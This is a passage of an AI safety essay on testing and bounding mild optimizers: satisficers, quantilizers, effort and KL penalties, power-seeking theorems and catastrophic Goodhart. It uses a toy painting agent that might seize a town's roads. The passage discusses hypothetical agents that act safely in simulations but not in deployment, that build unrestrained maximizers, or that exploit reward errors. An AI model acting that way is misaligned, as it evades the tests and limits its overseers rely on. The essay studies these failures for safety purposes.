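In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved a similar result for shopping, where prices and a budget determine the menu. Suppose paint costs $1 a can and tape costs $2 a roll, and a painter spends $5 on one can and two rolls. Two cans and one roll would have cost $4, so the painter apparently likes them less. Later the prices are swapped, and the painter spends $5 on two cans and one roll when one can and two rolls would have cost $4, which suggests the opposite preference. According to Afriat's theorem, if a finite list of purchases contains no cycle of this kind, however long, it fits some utility function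 under which more is better; otherwise it fits none. The assumption that more is better excludes the uniform utility function, which would fit any list.

### The satisficer that passes for a maximizer

A satisficer that always searches in the same order satisfies property α. In Osborne and Rubinstein's version, it takes the first option that reaches its threshold, or the last one it looks at if none does. Its choices fit a ranking that lists the satisfactory options in search order, followed by the unsatisfactory ones in reverse search order. From any menu, the satisficer picks the option that ranks highest.

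Suppose a satisficing painter has a threshold of 0.95 and considers the plan most likely to succeed first. Its ranking is 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, the same as the ranking by probability of success, so it and the maximizer choose the same plan from any menu made from these five. But if someone adds a sixth plan with an even higher probability of success to the end of its list, the satisficer still chooses plan 5, while the maximizer chooses the new one.

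A satisficing painter that considers the plan with the least effort first has the ranking 2, 3, 4, 5, 1. It applies one coat, as an agent that penalizes effort might. We can tell the two apart by offering only two plans, leaving the car alone and seizing the roads. If the agent that penalizes effort prefers one coat to two, its penalty per unit of effort must be above 0.04. Seizing the roads is then worth less than −19 to it, so it leaves the car alone, while the satisficer seizes the roads.

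If the search order can change from menu to menu, satisficing fits any pattern of choices. As Dean explains in the lecture slides *Search and Satisficing* (2017), we can suppose that every option reaches the threshold and that the agent always happened to look first at the one it chose. Calling an agent a satisficer can therefore be as empty as calling it a maximizer. *A Random Attention and Utility Model* (2021) covers a middle case, where the order is random but its probabilities stay the same across menus. That restriction makes the model testable, although one of the paper's main conditions fails if the threshold can also vary with the menu.

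A better solution is for the tester to control the order in which the agent sees its options. According to *Decisions over Sequences* (2022), satisficing is no longer equivalent to rational choice when the agent chooses from a sequence instead of a set. We could give a painter the same five plans in several orders. A maximizer of success would always seize the roads, while a satisficer would take the first plan that was good enough.

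Some thresholds depend on the menu by design. Barberà, de Clippel and colleagues (2018), in *Good Enough*, study choosers who are content with an option that ranks high enough among those available, for example in the top fifth. This kind of rule can be testable too. An agent that always takes one of its two best options never takes its worst option from a menu of three or more, so the description is false if every option is chosen from such a menu at some point. But such a rule would be a poor way to make a painter mild, because when the five plans are ranked by success, the top fifth contains only the plan to seize the roads.

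Quantilizers are easier to distinguish from maximizers. Suppose we add the plan of polishing the car, which never makes it pink, and ordinary painters choose it 60% of the time. The base probability of every other plan shrinks to 40% of its old value, so plans 3, 4 and 5 now have a combined base probability of only 0.08. The 0.1-quantilizer has to take the remaining 0.02 from plan 2, so the probability that it applies one coat rises from 0 to 0.2, though it never polishes the car. Adding an option can't make a maximizer more likely to choose one of the old ones, even if its tastes vary at random from day to day, so no such maximizer behaves like this quantilizer.

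### Choosing sums against the clock

If final choices don't reveal whether someone is satisficing, experimenters can record what the person would have chosen if stopped earlier. Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, had students at New York University choose from lists of 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money. Each amount was a sum written in words, such as "four plus eight minus four", with three or seven additions and subtractions. Students had to do the arithmetic to find the largest amount, which the researchers already knew.

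In the ordinary version of the task, 22 students made 657 choices. They missed the best sum almost 38% of the time, and on average they earned 17% less than they could have. The failure rate was about 7% when they chose among ten simple sums and 65% when they chose among forty complicated ones.

In the version designed to test satisficing, 76 students could change their selection as often as they liked for up to two minutes. The computer used the sum each student had selected at a random moment, revealed only afterward, so students had a reason to switch to a better sum as soon as they found one. A satisficer should switch only to more valuable sums, and should stop once a selection passes a fixed level. In a companion paper, *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, Caplin and Dean (2011) worked out exactly which records of provisional choices fit this kind of search.

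Most students behaved roughly like satisficers. Of the 76 students, 68 moved to more valuable sums more often than in at least 95% of simulated records of random choice. The estimated stopping level ranged from $6.36 for ten complicated sums to $15.54 for forty simple ones. A stopping rule with these levels fitted about 86% of decisions to stop or continue when the sums were simple and 78% when they were complicated, compared with 50% for random stopping. Caplin and colleagues found that if the students had examined every sum, their arithmetic errors would have had to be implausibly large to produce these choices. Such errors also didn't explain why the students so rarely moved to a worse sum.

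The results also bear on whether the students were instrumental satisficers, who stop early because looking further isn't worth the effort. Suppose examining another sum always has the same cost *k*. It's worth continuing as long as the next sum is expected to improve on the best one so far by more than *k*. The best stopping level *u*\* therefore satisfies

*k* = E[max(*u* − *u*\*, 0)],

where *u* is the value of the next sum. The length of the list doesn't appear in this equation.

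But the students' stopping levels did depend on the length of the list. In the ordinary version, the estimated level for simple sums was $10.05 with ten on the list and $16.38 with forty. We can calculate from the distribution used to generate the values that one more sum improves on $10.05 by about 32 cents on average, and on $16.38 by only 6 or 7 cents. So if the students were maximizing money minus a cost of looking, examining the same kind of sum must have felt about five times as costly when the list was short. Caplin and colleagues found another mismatch in the two-minute version, where later search was less likely to affect the payment. An optimizer would have lowered its stopping level over time, but they found no evidence that the students did. They suggest that the students may have used a rule of thumb that works adequately in many situations.

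Researchers can try similar methods on AI systems. Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move a chess network would have played if it had stopped at each layer, in effect recording its provisional choices. A log of the plans a system considers could also help. Dean (2017) points out in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* that a satisficer should choose the last option it examined, unless it examined all of them. That test depends on the log being accurate, and a system might have settled on a plan before writing anything down.

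### Mistakes that no cost of thinking explains

The description "it maximizes utility minus the cost of thinking" can be refuted, even though it can seem to excuse any mistake because the right answer might always have been too costly to find. Caplin and Dean (2015) show how in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*. For several decision problems, we need to know the payoffs, how likely each state of the world is, and how often the agent takes each action in each state. The behavior fits some cost of acquiring information if and only if it meets two conditions.

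The condition of *no improving action switches* requires the agent to make good use of whatever it has learned. Suppose half of all days are dry and half are damp, and an agent should paint on dry days and wait on damp ones. If it paints on 30% of dry days and 60% of damp ones, two thirds of its painting days are damp. It would do better by waiting whenever it was about to paint, so no cost of information can explain its behavior.

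The condition of *no improving attention cycles* compares different problems. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 on a small job and 10 on a large one, and the painter is right 90% of the time on small jobs but only 70% on large ones. Let *C*<sub>90</sub> and *C*<sub>70</sub> be the costs of the information behind these two levels of accuracy. For the painter to be optimizing on small jobs, the extra accuracy has to be worth its extra cost:

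*C*<sub>90</sub> − *C*<sub>70</sub> ≤ (0.9 − 0.7) × 1 = 0.2.

For it to be optimizing on large jobs, the same extra accuracy must not be worth it:

*C*<sub>90</sub> − *C*<sub>70</sub> ≥ (0.9 − 0.7) × 10 = 2.

They can't both be true. The painter would gain by swapping the attention it gives to the two jobs, so it isn't maximizing success minus any penalty for thinking. *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) shows that the requirement that no such swap brings a gain is a special case of the condition in Afriat's theorem.

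The test can rule out behavior only because it requires the same information to have the same cost in both jobs. If large jobs could make thinking more tiring, we could choose the costs separately for each job and explain any behavior that meets the condition on switching actions. If we observed only one job, we could explain any such behavior without assuming that costs vary between jobs.

### Steak, salmon and Shah's concession

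In a later exchange about his post on coherence arguments, Rohin Shah agreed that saying an agent maximizes expected utility isn't vacuous if we know what the agent would do in other circumstances. He didn't think this rescued the abstract argument for AI risk, because that argument assumes only that a system is intelligent, and we can't infer from that alone what the system would do in other circumstances.

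The concession needs a qualification, because counterfactual behavior is informative only if the same plan must have the same utility in different menus. Shah's indicator function already covers every possible history, including those in which someone offers the agent a different menu. A critic can likewise treat "one coat, chosen from five plans" and "one coat, chosen from three plans" as different outcomes. Distinguishing outcomes this finely rescued the fruit trader's victim, and here it makes every pattern of choice fit some utility function again.

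We can't simply forbid utilities that depend on the menu, though. Osborne and Rubinstein repeat an example from Luce and Raiffa (1957) about a man in an unfamiliar restaurant. The waiter offers him salmon or steak, and he orders salmon. The waiter then returns and adds snails and frog's legs to the options. The man detests both, but he changes his order to steak, because a restaurant that serves such things probably cooks a good steak. He breaks property α, but his choice is sensible because he learned something about the steak from the longer menu.

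A painter might have a similar reason to change its choice. If its owner provides a kit for building a robot guard, that suggests there are vandals nearby, so a second coat may be worthwhile even if the painter never uses the kit. We could also describe the median painter as having stable preferences, since it always ranks the middle position first.

The tester has to decide beforehand which differences between menus can matter, or the test won't be informative. The robot kit might count as a reason for a second coat because it's evidence about vandals. The fact that the list had five plans wouldn't count as a reason for anything. This takes judgment, as Broome's rule about outcomes did, but a tester who judges in advance can turn out to be wrong about the agent.

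### When seizing the roads gets easier

In the earlier example, the cost-counting agent with *λ* = 0.001 seized the roads when someone mistakenly entered the effort as 5 units instead of 500. Correcting the entry would have prevented this. But if better trucks really reduced the effort to 5 units, the agent would seize the roads even with correct numbers, because doing so would score 0.995 against 0.988.

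We can compare designs by asking how little effort the seizure would have to take before each of them switched to it.

| Painter | Usual plan | Seizes the roads when that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer of success | Roads | Any effort at all |
| Cost-counting, *λ* = 0.001 | Two coats and a check | Less than about 12 units |
| Cost-counting, *λ* = 0.05 | One coat | Less than about 2 units |
| Satisficer, least effort first | One coat | Less than 1 unit |
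| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | Two coats and a check | No switch: once in 1,000 jobs throughout |

Effort isn't part of the quantilizer's calculation, so its probabilities stay the same as long as the base distribution does. But the base distribution might change. If ordinary painters with fast trucks started seizing the roads in 1% of jobs, a quantilizer that learned from them would do it in 10%. A designer could prevent this by using only records from before the new trucks arrived. But the quantilizer would then be just as slow to adopt a harmless invention, such as a better spray gun, because it can't use any plan more than ten times as often as the old painters did.

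I think this is the most useful of the tests for AI, because drastic plans tend to take less effort as an agent becomes more capable. An agent restrained only by effort will become less restrained as it improves, even if nobody changes its objective. The designer was relying on the effort penalty to protect the town as well as to limit effort, and the town loses its roads whether the seizure takes 500 units of effort or 5. The agent would be right to take the plan once it became easy only if effort were all that mattered.

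### The same agent with a different goal

A useful painter has to paint cars blue as well as pink if its owner asks. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) argue in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that this flexibility is itself a source of risk. They call a way of making decisions *retargetable* from a set of outcomes *A* to another set *B* if, whenever its settings make it favor *A*, we can rearrange the settings so that it favors *B*. The settings might be the utilities of the outcomes. If there are always *n* such rearrangements, and they never produce the same new settings twice, then at least *n* times as many arrangements favor *B* as favor *A*.

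Their example is the video game Pac-Man, simplified so that the player dies to a ghost, eats a cherry or eats an apple. We can assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in six ways. A maximizer dies in the two arrangements that give the ghost 10 and survives in the other four. An agent that *minimizes* utility also survives in four of the six. Staying alive counts as seeking power here because it keeps more outcomes available.

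Heitzig had said he hadn't yet seen a formal argument that non-maximizers would be as likely to seek power as maximizers. Turner and Tadepalli provide a partial one. Their theorem covers any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options, including satisficers that choose at random from the options that reach the threshold and quantilizers whose base distribution gives every option the same probability. It doesn't cover a satisficer with a fixed search order or a quantilizer that copies a particular person's habits, and these can behave very differently. The table shows how many of the six arrangements make each outcome more likely, with a satisficing threshold of 3 and *q* = 0.5.

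| Agent | Survival more likely | Equal | Death more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Satisficer, random choice | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Satisficer that considers the ghost first | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Quantilizer, uniform base | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Quantilizer, base probability of the ghost 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The quantilizer in the last row stays close to its base distribution whatever its goal. The probability that our 0.1-quantilizer seizes the roads can't go above 0.001 under any utility function, so the same limit applies if its owner switches the goal from pink cars to blue cars or clean windows. The maximizer of success, in contrast, could have a use for the roads in all three jobs.

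The theorem does little to separate mild agents from others. For every rule it covers that always picks exactly one outcome, the probability of survival averages 2/3 over the six arrangements, because each outcome gets each utility equally often. An agent that ignores its goal and picks at random also survives with probability 2/3. So the result depends more on how many outcomes survival leaves open than on how hard the agent is trying.

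It also counts arrangements of utilities without estimating how likely developers are to train any of them into an agent. Half of the orderings in Pac-Man rank dying to the ghost above eating a cherry, and hardly anyone would want those. Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't prove that anyone will build AI systems that seek power against people's interests. The results aren't worrying if the system's aims match people's, and they don't apply if its decisions aren't retargetable. They are less worrying if we can redirect only the system's immediate actions, not the final outcomes.

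Retargetability requires ability as well as a suitable decision rule. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the learning algorithm DQN isn't good enough to get out of the first room, so it can't be made to visit other rooms by changing the rewards for items in them. Go-Explore explores much better and probably can be redirected this way. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable.

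An agent that always applied one coat of pink paint would remain safe when retargeted, but its owner couldn't get a blue car. A mild agent's goal has to affect which ordinary plans it chooses while hardly changing how often it takes drastic ones. The quantilizer partly achieves this, but it also can't use a good, unusual plan very often.

### Offering to build a maximizer

An agent that won't seize the roads itself may still be willing to build a machine that seizes them. Suppose a sixth plan is to build a machine that maximizes the probability of a pink car and leave it running. Building the machine takes 3 units of effort, and the machine will then spend 500 units seizing the roads. Under this plan, the probability of a pink car is 0.99999.

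A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 finds this plan acceptable, so its search order determines whether it builds the machine. For the cost-counting agent with *λ* = 0.001, the plan is worth about 0.997 if only the agent's own effort counts, which is more than two coats and a check are worth. If the machine's effort also counts, the plan is worth 0.497, and the agent rejects it. The designer therefore has to penalize the effort that the agent sets in motion as well as the agent's own effort. An aspiration-based agent could build the machine as part of a gamble, just as it could seize the roads.

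The same problem comes up if an agent can rewrite itself. Arbital distinguishes two desirable properties. A way of choosing is *reflectively consistent* if an agent that uses it would approve of building or becoming another agent that uses it. It is *reflectively stable* if the agent wouldn't also approve of changing to a different way of choosing. A satisficer can be reflectively consistent, because another satisficer may well reach its threshold. But it isn't reflectively stable, because a maximizer would reach the threshold too, so the satisficer would also approve of becoming one.

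Satisficers are also careless in the opposite direction. Given a policy with an expected utility of 0.98, a satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 would accept a 3% chance of following a worthless policy instead. Arbital considers a third design, the *meliorizer*, which keeps its current policy until it finds a better one. It can approve of another meliorizer, but it will become a maximizer if that has a higher expected utility. Arbital's "other-izer" problem, which it lists as open, is to find a reflectively stable rule that suits agents with limited computing power.

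Stability is easier for maximizers. An agent that maximizes its chance of success would refuse to turn itself into a one-coat painter, because the car would be less likely to end up pink. Stability is therefore not a sign of mildness, but a mild agent without it may not stay mild.

The quantilizer does better than the satisficer here because it doesn't treat every plan above a threshold as equally good. If ordinary painters build maximizers in one job out of 10,000, the 0.1-quantilizer does so in at most one out of 1,000. But this limit applies to each decision separately. At that rate, after 1,000 independent jobs the quantilizer would have a 63% chance of having built at least one maximizer, which could keep running after the job ended.

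It's also hard to say exactly what the agent should refuse to build. A painter that installs a thermostat to help the paint dry has built a device that forces the temperature toward a target, and nobody would mind. A program that compares quotes from paint suppliers and takes the lowest is a maximizer, and is probably harmless too. Many things an agent might reasonably build fall between these and the machine that seizes roads, and a ban on all maximization would exclude a lot of ordinary software.

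### Menus that nobody has offered

All these tests depend on what an agent would do in circumstances it may never have met. With five plans, a tester could offer all 26 menus, but with 20 plans there are over a million. Property α would let us predict most of the choices from a few, but only if we assume that the agent satisfies it, which is one of the things we were testing.

Ruling out rare behavior takes a lot of testing, even when the available options stay the same. To be 95% confident that a painter seizes the roads in fewer than one job in 1,000, we'd need about 3,000 independent trials in which it never did so. A weaker painter could pass easily because it can't work out how to seize any roads. Similarly, DQN's failure to leave the first room doesn't show that it prefers to stay. We would then learn little from the test about how a more capable painter would behave.

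Testers can't let a car-painting agent seize a real town, so they have to simulate one, and a capable agent might be able to tell. An agent that applies one coat in simulations but seizes real roads needn't violate any consistency condition, because "a pink car in a test" and "a pink car in the world" can be different outcomes with different utilities. Treating them as different isn't obviously cheating, since people care about that distinction too. The tester would like to assume that one ranking covers both, but has seen the agent's choices only in simulations.

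If a quantilizer follows its rule correctly and we know its base distribution, we can work out the cap on each plan's probability even for an untested menu, whatever other plans are on it. A trained network doesn't come with a rule like that. Its developers would have to find one inside it and show that the network still follows it when given a plan unlike any it has seen.

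## Judging mildness by the outcomes the agent brings about

An owner who can't read a painter's weights or offer it every menu can still look at the results of its work. Under the outcome-based criterion, an agent is mild if it doesn't bring about results that ordinary behavior would almost never produce. To apply this, we need a number for how unusual a result is.

### Optimization power in bits

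Yudkowsky proposed such a number in 2008, in *Measuring Optimization Power*. It requires a ranking of the possible outcomes and a measure over them, which for a finite list can be a simple count. We take the outcome that happened and find what share of all outcomes rank at least as high. The optimization power is

log<sub>2</sub>(1 / share),

in bits. A result that chance would match or beat one time in a million has about 20 bits, and every extra bit halves the size of the target.

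For the car painter, we can rank the plans by success and use the base distribution as the measure:

| Plan | Chance that an ordinary painter does at least as well | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Leave the car | 1 | 0 bits |
| 2. One coat | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 3. Two coats and a check | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| 4. Robot guard | 0.01 | 6.6 |
| 5. Paint supply and roads | 0.0001 | 13.3 |

Ordinary painters average 0.7 bits themselves, so a reading of one or two bits is nothing to worry about.

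These figures depend heavily on how we weight the plans and what we count as an outcome. If the measure gives all five plans equal weight, seizing the roads scores only log<sub>2</sub> 5 = 2.3 bits. If the outcome is just the color of the car, any agent that ends up with a pink one scores 0.4 bits, whether or not it seized the roads, because ordinary painters produce a pink car 77% of the time. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review, compares several proposals using a default distribution, which describes what we expect if the agent doesn't act or takes some default action. The base distribution has that role here.

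The amount of optimization we measure also depends on which ranking of outcomes we use. Yudkowsky asks how we know, after thirty coin tosses, that no mind wanted exactly that sequence. If one did, the result counts as 30 bits of optimization. He answers that the ranking must shorten our description of what happens, as in compression-based measures of goal-directedness.

Commenters on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that the score in bits doesn't measure how hard anyone tried. Wealth and power also let people reach unlikely goals, and one commenter distinguished optimization *power*, which we can observe from outside, from *effort*, which depends on the agent's internal search. A painter who inherits the town's roads can close them with a phone call and score 13.3 bits. Another who spends a year choosing a brush and then applies one coat scores 0.3. That seems acceptable for a safety measure,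 since the town cares about whether its roads are open.

### Distance from ordinary painters

Calculating optimization power requires the agent's ranking, which we may not know. We can instead use the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base distribution, used earlier as a penalty, which requires only the probabilities of the agent's choices. Like optimization power, it is measured in bits if the logarithms are base 2. An agent that always takes plan *a* has a divergence of log<sub>2</sub>(1/*b*(*a*)).

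| Painter | Divergence | Largest factor by which it raises any plan's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary painter | 0 bits | 1 |
| Always one coat | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Always leaves the car | 2.3 | 5 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | 2.35 | 10 |
| Cost-counting, *λ* = 0.001 (always plan 3) | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| Maximizer (always plan 5) | 13.3 | 10,000 |

The quantilizer's divergence cannot exceed log<sub>2</sub>(1/*q*), here log<sub>2</sub> 10 = 3.3 bits, because it never raises any plan's probability more than tenfold. The measure separates the maximizer from the rest, but it doesn't show the direction in which an agent departs from ordinary behavior, so a painter that never paints gets about the same score as the quantilizer.

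### How much harm a quantilizer can do

The last column of the table leads to the main guarantee for quantilizers. Let *h*(*a*) be the harm that plan *a* does, and suppose it is never negative. Since the quantilizer's probabilities satisfy *P*(*a*) ≤ *b*(*a*)/*q*,

Σ *P*(*a*)*h*(*a*) ≤ Σ (*b*(*a*)/*q*)*h*(*a*) = (1/*q*) × Σ *b*(*a*)*h*(*a*).

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. Suppose seizing the roads does 1,000 units of harm and the other plans do none. An ordinary painter's expected harm is 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1, the quantilizer's is 1, and the maximizer's is 1,000.

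The designer doesn't have to know what *h* is, just as they didn't have to know the costs that the adversary hid earlier. MIRI motivated quantilizers with the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and disregards whether it causes a crash. The bound covers the crash even though the agent's utility function doesn't include it.

The bound requires that *h* is never negative. Suppose one coat also does the town 1/6 of a unit of good. The average harm of the base distribution is then 0.1 − 0.6 × 1/6 = 0, but the quantilizer never applies one coat, so its expected harm is still 1. The bound also assumes that a plan does the same harm whoever carries it out. If townspeople usually talk human painters out of closing the roads but can't talk to a machine, harm estimates based on the old records will be too low.

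The guarantee comes from the cap on each plan, and a small divergence alone doesn't provide it. A painter could seize the roads in 23.6% of jobs and otherwise choose exactly as ordinary painters do. Its divergence would be about 2.35 bits, the same as the quantilizer's, but its expected harm would be 236. Divergence averages the logarithms of the increases, so nearly all of it can come from one terrible plan.

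The same argument works for any agent if we know the largest factor by which it raises any plan's probability. The painter that always applies two coats and does a check raises no plan's probability by a factor of more than 5.3, so on this measure it is milder than the 0.1-quantilizer, even though it picks its plan by maximizing.

### Four ordinary steps to a seizure

The bound holds for a single choice. If the painter makes many separate choices, the factors can multiply. Suppose seizing the roads takes four steps: buying spare paint, hiring trucks, parking them across the road and refusing to move. If ordinary painters take each step one time in ten, independently, they take all four in one job out of 10,000. Suppose also that each step ranks in the best tenth of the options when it comes up. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 that chooses afresh at every step then takes all four every time.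 It obeys the cap at each step, but over four steps the cap allows a factor of 10<sup>4</sup>.

If harm simply adds up from job to job, repetition is less serious. After 1,000 separate jobs, the quantilizer's expected harm is 1,000 units and an ordinary painter's is 100, so the ratio is still ten. Repetition is more serious when harm builds up through a sequence of choices that are each fairly common.

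The obvious remedy is to quantilize once, over complete plans for the job or even for the agent's lifetime, so that the factor of ten applies to the entire seizure. But this leaves the agent much less room to improve on ordinary behavior. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, note that for models that produce one action at a time, the lifetime divergence is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. A ceiling of 3.3 bits shared evenly among 1,000 decisions leaves 0.0033 bits for each. The agent could use most of the 3.3 bits on the few decisions that matter, but a job with many important decisions would still turn out much as an ordinary painter would have done it.

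### The imitation of a trusted painter

The more harm the base distribution contains, the more harm any bound relative to it allows. If ordinary painters use a poisonous primer in 5% of jobs, and the primer makes the paint hold best, the 0.1-quantilizer can use it in half of its jobs. A designer who knows about the primer can remove those jobs from the records. For unknown harms, the bound only guarantees that the agent will be at most ten times as bad as the painters the town already tolerates, which may not be good enough.

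A subtler problem arises if a machine has to learn the base distribution by watching the trusted painter. Suppose she would never seize the roads. An imitator has seen 9,998 of her jobs and no seizures. It estimates the chance of a seizure in the next job with Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary job of each kind and gives 1/10,000. A quantilizer that can multiply the imitator's probabilities by up to ten can then seize the roads as often as once in 1,000 jobs, even though the painter's true rate, multiplied by ten, is still zero.

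Cohen and colleagues prove that the same gap can make a limit on divergence fail. Training an imitator *β* on a trusted policy *τ* makes KL(*τ*‖*β*) small, and the designer then keeps KL(*π*‖*β*) small for the new agent *π*. But KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so KL(*π*‖*τ*) can still be infinite. This happens if *β* and *π* both give a small probability to something *τ* never does.

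Their main theorem concerns new situations. The trusted painter can be described as painting the way she always has, or as doing so only until she meets her first purple car and from then on doing whatever makes cars pink most reliably. If the second description takes 20 more bits to write down, an imitator that prefers shorter descriptions initially gives it about 2<sup>−20</sup> times the weight of the first. Until a purple car comes in, every job fits both descriptions equally well, so no amount of experience changes the ratio. When a purple car arrives, an agent can follow the second description exactly, for the rest of its life, at a total divergence of about 20 bits.

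In the general version, the number of bits depends on how long it takes to describe the utility function, the unprecedented event and a quantity that sets how close the agent gets to the maximum, plus a constant for the code that searches for plans. It doesn't depend on how long the agent maximizes. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They compare it to self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions missing from enormous datasets.

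Some limits still work despite this result. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 that chose among whole lifetimes would follow the purple-car policy with a probability of about 1 in 100,000, because its cap is ten times 2<sup>−20</sup>. A lifetime allowance of 20 bits or more is dangerous, though it can look tiny when spread over thousands of jobs.

The theorem assumes an ideal imitator that considers every computable description, which nobody can build. To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned a language model by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for diverging from the base model Mixtral-8x7B. The base model tended not to rule out simple behaviors, and the trained agent exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and say the systems of the time were too weak to show the full failure.

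Their proposed remedy is an imitator that asks for help when uncertain what the trusted person would do. It would ask when it encountered its first purple car, for example. In theory this avoids the problem, but the ideal version also needs unlimited computing, so they couldn't test it. Switching to another measure of distance doesn't help. They point out that *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of results, is much worse than KL. A limit of 0.01 on it would permit a seizure in one job out of a hundred, even if the imitator perfectly copied a painter who never seizes anything.

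### Rare errors with enormous rewards

Even with a perfect base distribution, a divergence penalty can fail because of errors in the reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward an agent sees as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value and *X* is an error. The result depends on how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding *t* falls more slowly than any exponential as *t* grows, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

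They prove that if the base policy's reward is heavy-tailed, an agent can make its average reward arbitrarily high while keeping its divergence from that policy arbitrarily small. It does this by getting reward above some huge threshold *t* with probability *c*/*t*, which adds roughly *c* or more to the average. In the table below, *c* is 10. Under the base policy, the heavy-tailed reward exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*² and the light-tailed reward with probability *e*<sup>−*t*</sup>.

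| Threshold *t* | New probability of exceeding it | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.86 bits | 14.0 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 14.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0002 | 14.4 |

In every row the agent gains at least 10 units of average reward. With a heavy tail, it can do this while behaving almost exactly like the base policy, by seeking rarer, larger rewards less often. With a light tail, the same strategy diverges from the base policy by about 14 bits at all three thresholds, and even the smallest divergence that gains 10 units is about 11 bits.

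If the rare, extremely high scores come from the error *X*, the agent achieves about the same true value as the base policy. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", though the agent need not do worse than the base policy. The same mathematics applies to harm. If the harm from ordinary behavior is heavy-tailed, a policy with almost no divergence can do an unlimited amount of harm on average. The quantilizer's bound avoids this problem because it limits how much the probability of each plan can increase.

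Quantilizers can still stop being useful when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also study an optimizer that samples from the base distribution conditioned on the reward being above a threshold, and suggest that this could represent a satisficer that takes random acceptable actions. A quantilizer does the same thing, since keeping the best fraction *q* means conditioning on a high score. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value falls back to its average under the base distribution as the threshold rises. Lowering *q* then adds risk and eventually brings no benefit.

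The results for light tails are much better. If the error *X* and the true value *V* are independent and light-tailed, and *V* has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the expected true value grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues admit that independence probably fails in practice. For example, if a reward model overrates long answers, its errors depend on the answer.

They tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha, by scoring tens of thousands of texts. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, but the one from Starling on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for texts that Starling would wrongly score very highly. Producing the best of these texts 1% of the time would have required more than 13 nats of divergence and raised the average reward by only two or three hundredths.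 The tests therefore found no way to get a very high reward from these models with little divergence, but both models were fairly small, and the search may have missed some texts.

Capping the reward prevents that failure. The painter's success probability lies between 0 and 1, so making a rare plan 0.01 more likely can raise it by at most 0.01. But the cap doesn't limit harm. A painter that seizes the roads instead of building the robot can gain only 0.00099 and still do 1,000 units of damage.

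Since then, the argument has moved from particular penalties to whether developers can know when to stop. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that trained models never exactly satisfy their stated objective, because models, data and computing time are finite, and that the stated objective never exactly matches what the developers meant. They call for a principled limit on optimization because nobody can tell in advance whether these gaps are harmless or disastrous. Their premises seem right, but don't determine where to put the limit. If we can't tell when further optimization becomes disastrous, we also can't tell whether a given limit stops it soon enough.

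### A little pressure, then too much

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* offers a theory of why there should be a best amount of optimization. It compares two kinds of ignorance. A robot running an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot maximizing a random reward function rearranges the world into something with no value to anyone. The paper calls performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold somewhere between these two levels.

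Its main theorem gives the minimum information about people's preferences that a proxy reward must contain to avoid catastrophe. With true rewards between −1 and 1, let *v* be the safety threshold and *w* a number slightly above the average result of maximizing a random reward. Let *p* be the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. Then

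information ≥ (1/*p*) × KL(*v*‖*w*),

where the last term is the divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities *v* and *w*. The factor 1/*p* is there because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. Naming one safe outcome isn't enough, so the proxy has to contain a long list of fallbacks.

With *v* = 0.5, *w* = 0.01 and *p* = one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, smaller than many photographs. The paper reaches astronomical amounts by assuming that a single outcome takes terabytes to specify and that the list needs millions or billions of outcomes. *w* would have to be around 2<sup>−16 trillion</sup> for the formula to give even one terabyte per fallback. Such a small value isn't absurd, because almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, but the size of the result depends on it.

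The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so a designer who learned that people dislike a blocked road on Monday would learn nothing about whether they dislike one on Tuesday. A second theorem lets rewards be the same within known groups of outcomes, but the rewards of different groups are still independent. Real reward models generalize more than this, though perhaps not well enough in strange situations. And the theorem covers only rewards for outcomes, so it doesn't apply to a designer who rewards the painter for working in the ordinary way.

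The paper's Goldilocks' Law concerns an agent that maximizes *λ* × expected proxy reward minus its divergence from a harmless starting distribution. This is the earlier divergence penalty with *λ* = 1/*τ*. For any limit on the information in the proxy, however small, some proxy and some *λ* above zero do better than harmless ignorance, as long as some harmless policies might be better than others.

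The five plans show the same pattern. Suppose each unit of harm cancels 0.01 of success, and the painter doesn't know this. Seizing the roads then has a true value of about −9.

| Optimization pressure, *λ* | Chance of seizing the roads | True expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary painter) | 0.0001 | 0.767 |
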